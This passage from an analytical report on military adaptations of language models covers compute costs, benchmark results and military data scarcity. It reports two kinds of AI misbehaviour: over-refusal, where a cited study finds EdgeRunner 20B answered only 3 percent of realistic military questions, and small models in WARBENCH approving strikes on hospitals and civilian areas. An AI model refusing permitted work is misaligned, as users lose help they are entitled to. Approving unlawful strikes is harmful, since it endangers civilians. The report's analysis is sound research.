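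Developers have trained whole models from scratch for less than 10^25 FLOP. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters and about 8.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *ALLaM* (2024), on a Saudi national program's family of Arabic and English models, estimates 5 million A100 chip-hours for the project's entire training period, at 135 to 167 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip. The program used up to 1,024 chips at a time, and its total for all the models was 2.4 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the second-lowest figure in the table.

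Memory is a more immediate problem than the number of operations when adapting a very large model. A mixture of experts reduces the computation for each token, but all trillion weights still have to fit in chip memory. Full fine-tuning typically needs around 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer data, or 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. An eight-chip B200 server has 1.4 terabytes, so the job would occupy at least 12 servers, or 96 chips, even with very little training text. SALUTE needed two or three chips. LoRA would need far less memory than full fine-tuning, which is the main reason to expect militaries to use it on models of this size.

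### What could raise the bill

The figures so far cover one final training run each, but projects rarely produce their final model on the first attempt. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, most with a single pass over the data to save computing. If 30 of the runs took one pass and 10 took ten passes, the project used 13 times as much computing as the final run, or 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If each stage took about as long as it did for the final model, the versions that Park and colleagues trained for comparison needed roughly 250 more chip-hours, half as much again as Salute-LLM itself.

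Generating synthetic training data also takes computing power. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. Generating text therefore takes less computing than training on it unless the teacher model has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. SALUTE's teacher had only 3 billion. If it read and wrote 3,000 tokens for every question-and-answer pair, it used about 5 × 10^18 FLOP on all 255,000 pairs, one percent of the training total.

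In chip time, however, generating the examples took up about 46 of the third TRACLM's 72 hours, because chips work much less efficiently when they produce text one token at a time.

Some of this effort does not improve the model. FitzGerald and colleagues had the larger gpt-oss-120b write out reasoning for their full set of records, but every model they trained with that reasoning did worse than its counterpart trained without it. Generating the reasoning took about a fifth as much computing as the final training run, assuming 1,000 tokens per record.

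Commercial developers generate far more synthetic text than any published military project. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating that much text with a teacher model that has 32 billion active parameters would take 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 20 times the lowest legal figure. Generating text on this scale is one way to make up for a shortage of training text.

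Reinforcement learning could add more computing than either trial runs or synthetic data. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it. Because the model generates its own training text, the size of the military library no longer limits how much computing the training can use.

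FitzGerald and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as something they are investigating, so its computing needs have to be estimated from a hypothetical case. Suppose a team has 10,000 planning exercises and a model with 32 billion active parameters. The model makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at every exercise, and the team repeats the process ten times. This would take 16 billion tokens and 4 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the figure for SALUTE. With long agentic tasks of 100,000 tokens each, the total would rise to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the lowest figure but is still more than 200 times smaller than 10^25.

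Video is the other plausible reason that fine-tuning could need much more computing, because armed forces have far more footage than doctrine. If a model processes one frame per second and turns each frame into 256 tokens, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens. At that rate, SALUTE's corpus has as many tokens as 116 hours of video. A hundred drones that each film for six hours a day would collect enough footage in a year that training a model of Kimi K2.5's size on it once would take more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 57 million hours of footage. These numbers depend heavily on the frame rate and on how much the model compresses each image. Many military tasks with video also need only a small, specialized recognition model.

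### Training once, running every day

A military trains a model a few times a year at most, but its staff may use the model every working day. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that this use would cost $249 a year per user on a commercial cloud, based on GPT-5 prices. They assume an average question involves 10,890 tokens of input, mostly earlier conversation, and 2,625 tokens of output.

That estimate of cloud costs is too high. The team assumes 25 questions per workday, based on ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week from 750 million users, but those figures work out to 24 messages per user per week, or about five per workday. Correcting this lowers the cost to around $50 a year. The error happens to favor the locally run models that the team's company sells.

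Even at the lower rate, running EdgeRunner 20B soon takes more computing than training it. One person who asks it five questions per workday uses about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP a year. About 700 such users would together use as much computing in a year as the final training run. Only 15 would be needed if they gave the model agentic tasks instead, for which FitzGerald and colleagues assume about 650,000 tokens each.

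GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, has almost 1.7 million users. If they all used a model as small as EdgeRunner 20B at these rates, questions and answers would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, over 2,000 times as much as the training run. Agentic tasks would take about 10^25 FLOP a year, as much as the European threshold, which counts only training. These estimates are high because many registered users will rarely log in and servers can store and reuse their work on text they have already processed.

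If everyone works the same 2,000 hours a year and the chips run at 10 percent of peak, the whole force would need about 130 B200s for questions and answers and about 6,000 for agentic work. The assumed rate is low because answering questions uses chips less efficiently than training does. At commercial cloud prices, the bill would be about $85 million a year for questions and answers and $2.1 billion for agentic work.

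With a small model, a military can do much of this work on computers it already owns. The compressed gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, it generated 262 tokens per second on a high-end consumer graphics card and 23 on a MacBook Air. At those speeds, answering the average question would take about 11 seconds on the graphics card and nearly two and a half minutes on the laptop.

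## How well do small adapted models do on military tasks?

FitzGerald and colleagues make the boldest claim for a small military model. They report that EdgeRunner 20B, which runs on a laptop, matches or beats GPT-5 on most of their military tests. GPT-5 was among the best models when they ran the comparison in 2025.

EdgeRunner 20B was trained on 1.6 million questions and answers generated by other language models. One model summarized each military document. A second used the summary as context to write questions and answers from passages in the document, and a third approved, corrected or discarded each pair.

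They then tested the result on four sets of questions. The combat arms set has 180 questions, mostly about infantry. The combat medic set has 446, the cyber operations set has 142, and a general set called mil-bench-5k has 5,000. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions without AI. The other three sets came from a modified version of the pipeline that produced the training data, and three Army officers checked them.

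GPT-5 and EdgeRunner 20B answered in free text, without retrieval. Both have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which made twelve comparisons in all. A judge model built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same setting. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. FitzGerald and colleagues named a winner when the p-value was below 0.05.

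| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (180) | −5%, p = 0.752, tie | −27%, p = 0.102, tie | −35%, p = 0.023, win |
| Combat medic (446) | −8%, p = 0.574, tie | +32%, p = 0.082, tie | +69%, p = 0.002, loss |
| Cyber (142) | +24%, p = 0.512, tie | +39%, p = 0.420, tie | −9%, p = 0.805, tie |
| General (5,000) | +5%, p = 0.002, loss | −5%, p = 0.003, win | −5%, p = 0.005, win |

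That is three wins, two losses and seven ties. EdgeRunner 20B also kept nearly all the general ability of its base model, gpt-oss-20b. In 18 comparisons on public tests of science, mathematics, instruction-following and similar skills, it did significantly worse than the base model only once, on school mathematics at low effort.

### Do the ties amount to parity?

A tie here means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5. Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range for the true difference, from 56 percent fewer errors to 135 percent more. To show that the models perform equally well, the team would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and then show that the plausible range fell within that limit.

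The wins are also less secure than they look, because twelve comparisons have a fair chance of producing at least one "significant" difference by luck. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by twelve, giving about 0.004. Both losses remain significant at that threshold, but only one of the three wins does, the one on the general test at medium effort.

FitzGerald and colleagues keep the absolute scores secret, but their error bars put a ceiling on how many mistakes GPT-5 can have made. If e is the share of marks a model lost, n the number of questions and s the standard error as a fraction of e, then

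e ≤ 1 / (1 + n × s²)

For GPT-5 at medium effort on the cyber test, s is 0.41, so it lost at most 4 percent of the marks, or fewer than six questions' worth. EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors, a difference of about two questions at most. By the same calculation, GPT-5 lost at most 5.5 percent of the marks on the combat medic test, 18 percent on combat arms and 40 percent on the general test. The cyber and medic questions were too easy for GPT-5 to show how much better it might be on hard ones. On the general test, EdgeRunner 20B won by about two percentage points at most.

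The origin of the questions probably helped EdgeRunner 20B. The team removed test questions that closely matched training records, but the model could still benefit from a familiar style of question and answer, as Salute-LLM could. One sample question from the general set asks how "systemic disruption" helps defeat an enemy in a city, and the reference answer lists three mechanisms under headings. GPT-5 could give a sensible answer that emphasized other points and lose marks for it. EdgeRunner 20B has no wins on the cyber test, the only one a person wrote from scratch, but that test is too small to support a firm conclusion.

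A more basic problem is that the paper gives no military scores for the unadapted gpt-oss-20b. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the result came from the 1.6 million training records and how much from OpenAI's original model. Outsiders cannot test the original model on the same questions because the company keeps them private for national security reasons, though it offers audits to American service members and civil servants.

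Most of the questions test knowledge of doctrine. A typical one asks which steps a medic should take under a particular Army manual to prevent disease in the field. Soldiers need such answers, but they could also look them up. GPT-5 had to answer from memory. EdgeRunner's product includes retrieval, so letting both models search the manuals would have made the test closer to real use.

A soldier may also get no answer. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that EdgeRunner 20B answered only 3 percent of 221 realistic military questions that Army veterans had written because they expected models to refuse them.

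### What the tuning runs found

The team's trial runs are more informative than the headline comparison because they show how results changed with the training settings. The table gives errors on the general test at medium effort, relative to the final EdgeRunner 20B. The standard error is about 2 points in most rows.

| Passes over the data | Records per update | Learning rate | Reasoning traces | Change in errors |
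|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (final model) | 1,536 | 0.000001 | no | 0 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.000001 | no | +3% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.000001 | no | +2% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.000001 | yes | +8% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.000001 | yes | +13% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.000005 | no | +31% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.000005 | yes | +56% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.00001 | yes | +128% |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. In the bottom rows, the model made 13 percent more errors than the final version at the lower learning rate, and 128 percent more when the rate was ten times higher and the other settings were unchanged. On the combat arms questions, those figures were 35 and 515 percent. FitzGerald and colleagues also found that small batches disturbed the model's reasoning.

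The cleanest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where adding reasoning traces, the working that gpt-oss-120b wrote out, raised errors on the general test by about 6 points. On the combat medic questions, the run with traces did slightly better at low and medium effort, but by less than the margin of error. The team suspects that simple questions and answers work best for adding knowledge.

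The eight-pass run did no better on the general test than the one-pass run, and both used the same text format for conversations. The final model used another format, ten passes and larger batches, but its lead over the one-pass run is within the margin of error. One pass, with a tenth of the final model's computing, might therefore have been enough for general military knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues still recommend five to ten passes, and the eight-pass run made fewer errors than the one-pass run on the combat medic questions.

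These results make the missing baseline more important. The best runs changed the weights very gently, and training on the data more than once made little difference. The model may have learned what it needed in one pass, or it may have already known most of the answers. SALUTE is better evidence that adaptation adds knowledge, because Park and colleagues also tested the unadapted models, and their adapted model beat both versions of Qwen3-8B on all eight types of task.

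### Planning under the laws of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a much harder task than recall. Each model has to act as a tactical commander and draft a course of action for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Many of the scenarios contain a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building.

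Each plan received up to ten points for target choice, force allocation, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the team converted these points to a scale from 0 to 1. A separate compliance score measures how often the model avoided breaking international humanitarian law when it had the opportunity to break it. The decision scores below are averages over all scenarios, calculated from the published scores for each terrain type.

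| Model | Decision quality (0–1) | Legal compliance (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

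The large open-weight models in the middle of the table score fairly close to the closed ones. The small models at the bottom score far below both. They often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these sites. Even in open desert, where every model did best, the small ones scored no more than 0.39.

None of the three is a military derivative, however. They are general models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, about as many as EdgeRunner 20B uses on each token but far fewer than it has in total. Models that named the relevant legal limits also tended to respect them, so much of the legal problem seems to be a failure to notice them, which training on law-of-war manuals could plausibly reduce. Reasoning at length helped only a little, raising Qwen3.5-4B's compliance from 38.5 to 42.4 percent.

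Compression made the small models worse. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut Phi-3 Mini's decision score from 0.22 to 0.12 and its legal compliance from 35 to 12 percent. This matters for laptops and vehicles, which have limited memory. EdgeRunner 20B would not necessarily lose as much, because OpenAI released the model it is based on in a 4-bit format, and FitzGerald and colleagues report scores for the compressed version.

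The large models had serious weaknesses too. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to follow one version of events without addressing the contradiction.

The scoring is flawed because the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models being tested. They followed checklists written by military lawyers and agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. Favoritism might affect the order at the top of the table, but it could hardly explain a gap between 0.84 and 0.17. It is also hard to say whether 0.84 is good without scores from human officers.

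*ARMOR 2025* tests the same body of law more directly, with 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It found significant gaps among 21 commercial models. Its questions test whether a model can choose the right answer, whereas WARBENCH tests whether the model applies the law while trying to win.

### Maps and operation orders

Staff officers spend much of their time combining information from orders, maps and spreadsheets. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this work, based on a training scenario. Experts wrote more than 100 questions about the scenario, using 50 maps. The model has to find the right files, read them with software tools and combine the information. Some questions describe a mission that cannot succeed, to test whether the model detects the problem.

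On a sample of 60 questions, GPT-4o answered 58.3 percent correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 26.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.7 percent. This ranking is weak evidence of planning ability, because the team stopped each model after ten steps to save money, and the models that described their intentions at length often used up their steps before answering. GPT-4o, an older model that started using the tools immediately, got 15 of the 20 hardest questions right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none. GPT-4o got only 8 of the 20 easiest right, because models often tried to answer those without opening a file.

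The introduction also lists two small open models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2-VL 7B, among the models evaluated, but the results table omits them. Both are about the size of a typical military derivative, so their scores would have been the most useful here. All four models in the table are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do much better with a higher step limit.

### Tests with pilots and image analysts

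Two small studies from Brazil had potential users try offline models. The researchers gave ordinary open-weight models access to manuals through retrieval, without fine-tuning them.

Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, asked three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots to rate answers to five questions about one chapter of a public air combat manual. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores were 4.40 for Mistral NeMo 12B, 4.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.00 for Qwen 2.5 14B. With three raters and five questions, these differences mean very little. Every pilot gave every model a 3 for the question on the weaknesses of a formation called the Fighting Wing. This suggests a problem with the retrieval software, which all three models shared. It selected five passages for each question but had room to pass only about three to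 the model.

The other study, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026), compared a model with four of the air force's image analysts on a ten-question test about a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. The analysts, who could consult the manual, scored 10, 10, 10 and 8. Qwen 2.5 14B, running on a laptop with retrieval, scored 8.

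The researchers describe this as matching the human score, but it matched only the lowest of the four human scores. Qwen took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, compared with an average of 26.5 minutes for the analysts. It took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, when it also had to give the justifications an analyst would need to check its answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 7 questions right without justifications and 5 with them.

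The analysts have not yet used the system in their work. They wrote a reconnaissance report by hand so that the team could measure how much effort it took, and the team plans to repeat the task with the model's help. The second stage will be more useful because it will test whether the software makes the analysts' job easier.

Conversations with CamoGPT, an existing US Army chatbot, are a better source of realistic questions. EdgeRunner and the Army's AI Integration Center drew on 1.4 million of them to tune a newer model, EdgeRunner-Camo, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an article in The Defense Post. The new model reportedly makes up to 37 percent fewer errors on important military tasks.

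Questions that soldiers actually asked are a better guide to what they need than questions a model generated from manuals. But the "up to" figure is only the best result, and the developers removed questions that needed outside tools or further retrieval, which may have been some of the hardest. The result also measures answer quality, not whether units worked faster or made fewer mistakes, which would take a field trial to measure.

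### Where small models keep up and where they fall behind

Small adapted models come closest to frontier models on short questions about published doctrine. The answers are stable and fairly compact, and a model can learn many of them in a few hours of training. Even on these questions the evidence is mixed, since GPT-5 beat Salute-LLM by 6 points on the Salute-LLM project's own multiple-choice test. A slightly weaker model may be adequate for a soldier without a network connection, particularly if it can also search the manuals.

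At high reasoning effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 69 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the combat medic test. Both models probably answered the great majority of the questions correctly, but mistakes in battlefield medicine can kill patients.

The gap is widest in planning, where a model has to weigh terrain, forces and legal limits together. The small models tested were general ones, so a good military derivative might do better. But it would have to improve enormously to catch up, and training on doctrine alone is unlikely to be enough, because these tasks depend on the base model's general reasoning ability. A military with more computing power would probably gain more by starting from a large open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored more than three times as high as any of the small models without any military training.

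The comparison with GPT-5 is also dated. FitzGerald and colleagues used the version from August 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 by the time Li and colleagues published their results in March 2026. Small base models have improved too, so a newly adapted model would start from a better base than EdgeRunner 20B did.

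## Is military data scarcer than computing power?

Adapting a small model can cost as little as a few hundred dollars in chip time, but this does not show that military data is scarce, because there could be enough computing power and enough data.

The main inputs to a military derivative are specialist data, computing power for training and the quality of the base model. It is more useful to ask which of these is binding than whether data is scarcer than computing power. An input is binding if increasing it would improve the model and increasing the others would not. The binding input can differ from task to task.

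Computing power does not seem to limit the training of small models. EdgeRunner 20B, for instance, did almost no better on general military questions after ten passes over its training data than after one. It is harder to tell whether more data would have helped, because few projects have trained the same model with and without an extra body of text.

### The French experiment

The closest case is a French competition whose organizers supplied about 9,000 documents: defense ministry web pages, Wikipedia articles and 2,864 internal files, including doctrine, lessons learned and regulations. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* describes the entry by the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France, which adapted the chat version of Mistral 7B, first with the supplied documents alone (48.6 million tokens), then with 10,910 press articles added (another 11.5 million tokens).

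The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to generate most of the training questions and nearly all of the test questions from the supplied documents. The first three columns show percentages of correct answers. The last column shows the grades, from 0 to 5, that another OpenAI model gave to summaries.

| Model | Facts (2,029 questions) | Acronyms (128) | Multiple choice (2,083) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
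| Mistral 7B, unadapted | 5.6 | 3.9 | 57.5 | 3.24 |
| Fine-tuning on generated questions | 9.2 | 3.9 | 65.4 | 3.93 |
| Fine-tuning with acronym and long-answer exercises added | 6.8 | 8.6 | 64.4 | 3.86 |
| Same fine-tuning, after continual pretraining on the supplied documents | 10.3 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 2.10 |
| Press articles added to the continual pretraining | 13.2 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 2.66 |
| Questions about the articles added to the fine-tuning | 12.0 | 14.8 | 65.1 | 2.58 |
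| General French examples added to the fine-tuning | 11.3 | 14.8 | 65.6 | 3.66 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), unadapted | 6.5 | 7.0 | 68.1 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, unadapted | 9.6 | 10.9 | 69.1 | 3.83 |

Adding the press articles to the continual pretraining, with everything else unchanged, raised the factual score from 10.3 to 13.2 percent. This gain of about 59 correct answers is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on acronyms was only six questions. Training on the articles used about 4 extra kilowatt-hours, or roughly a euro's worth of electricity. Part of the gain may reflect more focused answers rather than more knowledge, because the model trained only on the supplied documents often rambled or repeated itself.

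More data did not always help. When the team added about 33,000 questions and answers about the articles to the fine-tuning data, all three knowledge scores fell slightly. The addition that helped with summaries was 5,891 general French examples unrelated to defense.

The base model mattered most on multiple choice, where a model can often rule out wrong answers by reasoning. Mistral Small, which had no defense training, beat every adapted version on these questions. But on factual questions it scored half as high as the best adapted model. By the binding test, the base model limited multiple-choice performance and specialist data limited factual recall.

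Even 13.2 percent is a poor score, and missing data does not explain it. During continual pretraining, the model went over all the supplied text three times, including the tenth that the team had set aside for test questions. Some failures came from strict scoring, which required the reference wording or an accepted variant, and others from generated questions that made no sense without the source document. Still, the result suggests that a few passes of training do not reliably store individual facts.

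### Who holds the data

The French team worked mostly with text that was public or that the ministry was willing to share. Other kinds of military data are much harder to get.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Why it is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Public doctrine and news | Anyone can download it | There are only tens or hundreds of millions of tokens |
| Restricted manuals and maintenance records | Armed services and equipment makers | Scattered, partly on paper, sometimes proprietary |
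| Sensor and battlefield recordings | Forces that fight or patrol | Wars are rare, and forces keep little of what they record |
| Intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies | Secret, and often collected from people who never agreed to it |
| Expert judgments for testing | Officers, medics, analysts, military lawyers | Each one takes an expert's time |

The shortage of expert judgments gets little attention, but without them a military cannot tell whether more data helped, so it cannot test whether data is the binding constraint. The French team scored its models on only 50 defense items from the organizers. Ten of these were factual questions, of which the unadapted Mistral 7B got one right and the best adapted versions got six. The gain was much larger than on the generated questions, but ten questions are too few for a reliable result.

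### Exclusive data in Israel and Ukraine

Israel's military set out to build its own language model largely because it had data that commercial developers lacked. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, from a March 2025 joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, describes a model under development in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit. According to one source, the unit trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations.

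The project's self-described lead, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a public lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing. Israeli intelligence wanted a model that could process the spoken dialects, but transcripts of everyday conversation hardly exist online, so even small talk with no intelligence value was useful for training.

In the project's first year, though, the main obstacles seem to have been model access and expertise rather than data. The army set up a team after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but OpenAI refused it direct access to its model and the team made little progress. Progress picked up after October 2023, when reservists with experience at technology companies joined the unit.

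The model's size and starting point are not public, so its training compute can only be guessed. One hundred billion words is about 130 billion tokens, over 1,200 times as much as SALUTE's corpus. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one pass through that text would take 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speeds and rental prices used earlier for B200 chips, this would take about 17,000 chip-hours and cost $64,000 to $165,000. Another army that could afford the computing still could not buy the conversations used for training.

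The conversations came from a population living under military rule. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was building a tool from the private conversations of people it had no reason to suspect, and that the tool might later make them suspects. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

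Ukraine has exclusive footage from the front. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported that in January 2026 the country launched the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and test their algorithms. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to УНН's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, describes the Avengers AI Labs platform, which holds about 5 million images and video frames. Britain became its first foreign partner in August, and Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British companies may train on the data.

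Foreign partners can train models on Ukraine's footage but cannot take it away. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that this gives Ukraine lasting leverage, because a partner that leaves loses access to new footage. They also stress that operators with combat experience have labeled the data.

Training on this data also takes little computing power. If each frame becomes 256 tokens, 5 million frames are about 1.3 billion tokens, and one pass with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about an eighth of SALUTE's total. However, much of this data is for training vision models that recognize targets for drones, so it is weaker evidence about language models, which can learn a good deal about war from public text.

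Some forces are short of data only because they fail to save it. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and Steckler and Winter-Levy quote the surface fleet's chief technology officer as saying the fleet captures "minuscule percentages" of that.

### What classification does to a data set

The Pentagon already runs commercial models on classified networks, where they can process secret documents but are not trained on them. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported plans for secure environments where companies would train military versions of their models on classified material, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would follow tests with unclassified data and would use copies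 of the models in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a security clearance to see any of it.

Training a model on secrets is difficult partly because governments restrict access to them in two ways. A clearance sets the highest level of secrecy a person can see, but much sensitive material is also divided into compartments, each open only to people who need it for their work. Retrieval software can enforce these divisions by checking a user's permissions before it opens a document. But training mixes all the documents into the same weights, and nobody can reliably tell which weights hold which secret. The safe course is to restrict the model to people with access to every compartment in its training data, which may leave very few users.

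A military could instead train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but three compartments allow seven combinations and ten allow 1,023. Training one LoRA correction for each compartment would take less computing power, and the software would load only the corrections for compartments the user is allowed to see. But corrections trained separately would not capture connections between compartments, and finding such connections is one of the main reasons to give a model intelligence reports.

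A model can also repeat sensitive information it learned in training. daily.dev's summary of the MIT Technology Review report gives the example of a model revealing an operative's identity to someone in the military without the right clearance. Experts considered leaks to the public internet manageable and leaks between departments harder to prevent. If a document is found to be too sensitive, an administrator can delete it from a retrieval index in seconds, but removing it reliably from a model's weights requires going back to a version that was not trained on it and retraining without it.

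Classification also makes the data more expensive to prepare. Commercial developers can hire outside contractors to label examples, but only cleared staff can label secret ones, and most of them already have other work. To generate questions, the French team sent its documents to GPT-4.1-mini on an outside server. Secret files could not be sent there, so the teacher model would have to run inside the classified enclave, on chips that other users also want.

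### The PLA's data problem

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a war in over four decades. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Their authors include PLA officers, defense engineers and civilian academics, and several worry that the PLA lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons.

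They consider exercises a poor substitute because exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Simulations take time and money, and may look quite different from real battles. Even combat data would be hard to label, because an enemy tries to deceive and nobody may know afterwards what a sensor actually detected. Other complaints are bureaucratic. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy write that some military data exists only on paper, which introduces errors and keeps other units from training on it.

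Bresnick cautions that these are the writers' perceptions, and that they may not know about the PLA's latest secret work. The articles also predate most of the interest in large language models, and many concern weapons and sensors. One remedy the writers propose is transfer learning, or reusing what a model learned on one problem to solve a similar one. Adapting a foundation model is a form of transfer learning, so the open-weight models released since then have eased part of the shortage.

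More recent Chinese writing shows that text is also scarce. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, cites a 2023 article by researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who complained that they had too few documents on foreign defense technology to train a language model and that state secrets were difficult to use. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defense institute proposed getting around part of the problem by training a military language model on five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data. The application describes what the institute would like to do, but it is not evidence that anyone has assembled the data.

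Censorship could make the existing data worse. FPRI (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political filtering may leave military models with sanitized information and make China overconfident about a war over Taiwan. Haver raises a similar concern about training on ideologically biased analysis. These concerns are plausible but hard to check from outside. Collecting more reports would not solve the problem if they were filtered in the same way.

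### What can stand in for military data

Armies can often manage without much specialist data. SALUTE showed that synthetic questions help a model learn from the documents an army already has, but such questions cannot supply a fact missing from both the documents and the teacher model, such as the radar signature of a foreign aircraft. Simulation can produce new examples when its designers understand the physics or rules involved. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes PLA interest in simulation as a source of training data for a future "command brain". But if the simulated enemy behaves unrealistically, the model will learn tactics that work in the simulation and may fail against a real enemy.

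Retrieval is the strongest alternative for documents. Fortune (2026) describes government systems that keep sensitive files in a walled-off library. The low factual scores in the French experiment support this approach. A technician who needs a torque setting should get the current page of the manual, even if the model has trained on the manual. Retrieval helps less with material such as text in an unfamiliar dialect, which the model has to understand before it can use.

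General reasoning ability can also make up for some missing data. GPT-5, a general model, beat Salute-LLM on Salute-LLM's own multiple-choice test, just as Mistral Small beat the adapted French models. But a model cannot work out what a unit's internal acronym stands for unless the context makes it clear.

For most staff work, military data is probably not a binding constraint in the strict sense, because a better base model with good retrieval would also improve the results. Data is most plausibly binding for tasks whose essential information never reached the internet, such as understanding spoken dialects or recognizing targets from a particular sensor.

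### When chips are the tighter limit

Running a model for a whole military takes far more chips than training it. Agentic work by every GenAI.mil user would occupy about 6,000 B200s even with a small model, by the earlier estimate. A military cannot meet that demand on a classified network by renting spare capacity from a public cloud.

China faces a tighter supply of chips. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced US-designed chips. Ocean-monitoring projects needed so much data and computing that the PLA issued specific requests for storage and computing resources for them. Bresnick writes in CEPA's online journal that Beijing still depends on foreign chips for high-end AI applications and that US export controls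 have slowed it somewhat.

Chips for running models also limit which base model a force can use. Stored at 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one eight-chip B200 server but not in a vehicle or on a laptop. A unit without such a server, or a connection to one, must use a smaller model. The smaller model may do nearly as well at looking up doctrine. But small models did far worse than large ones at planning in WARBENCH, so more chips would probably improve the unit's planning more than additional manuals would.

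## What have researchers linked to China's military built on others' models?

Six researchers built ChatBIT, the Chinese military derivative that has attracted the most attention. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. They published their paper in 2024 in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), and it lists one grant, from Beijing's natural science fund.

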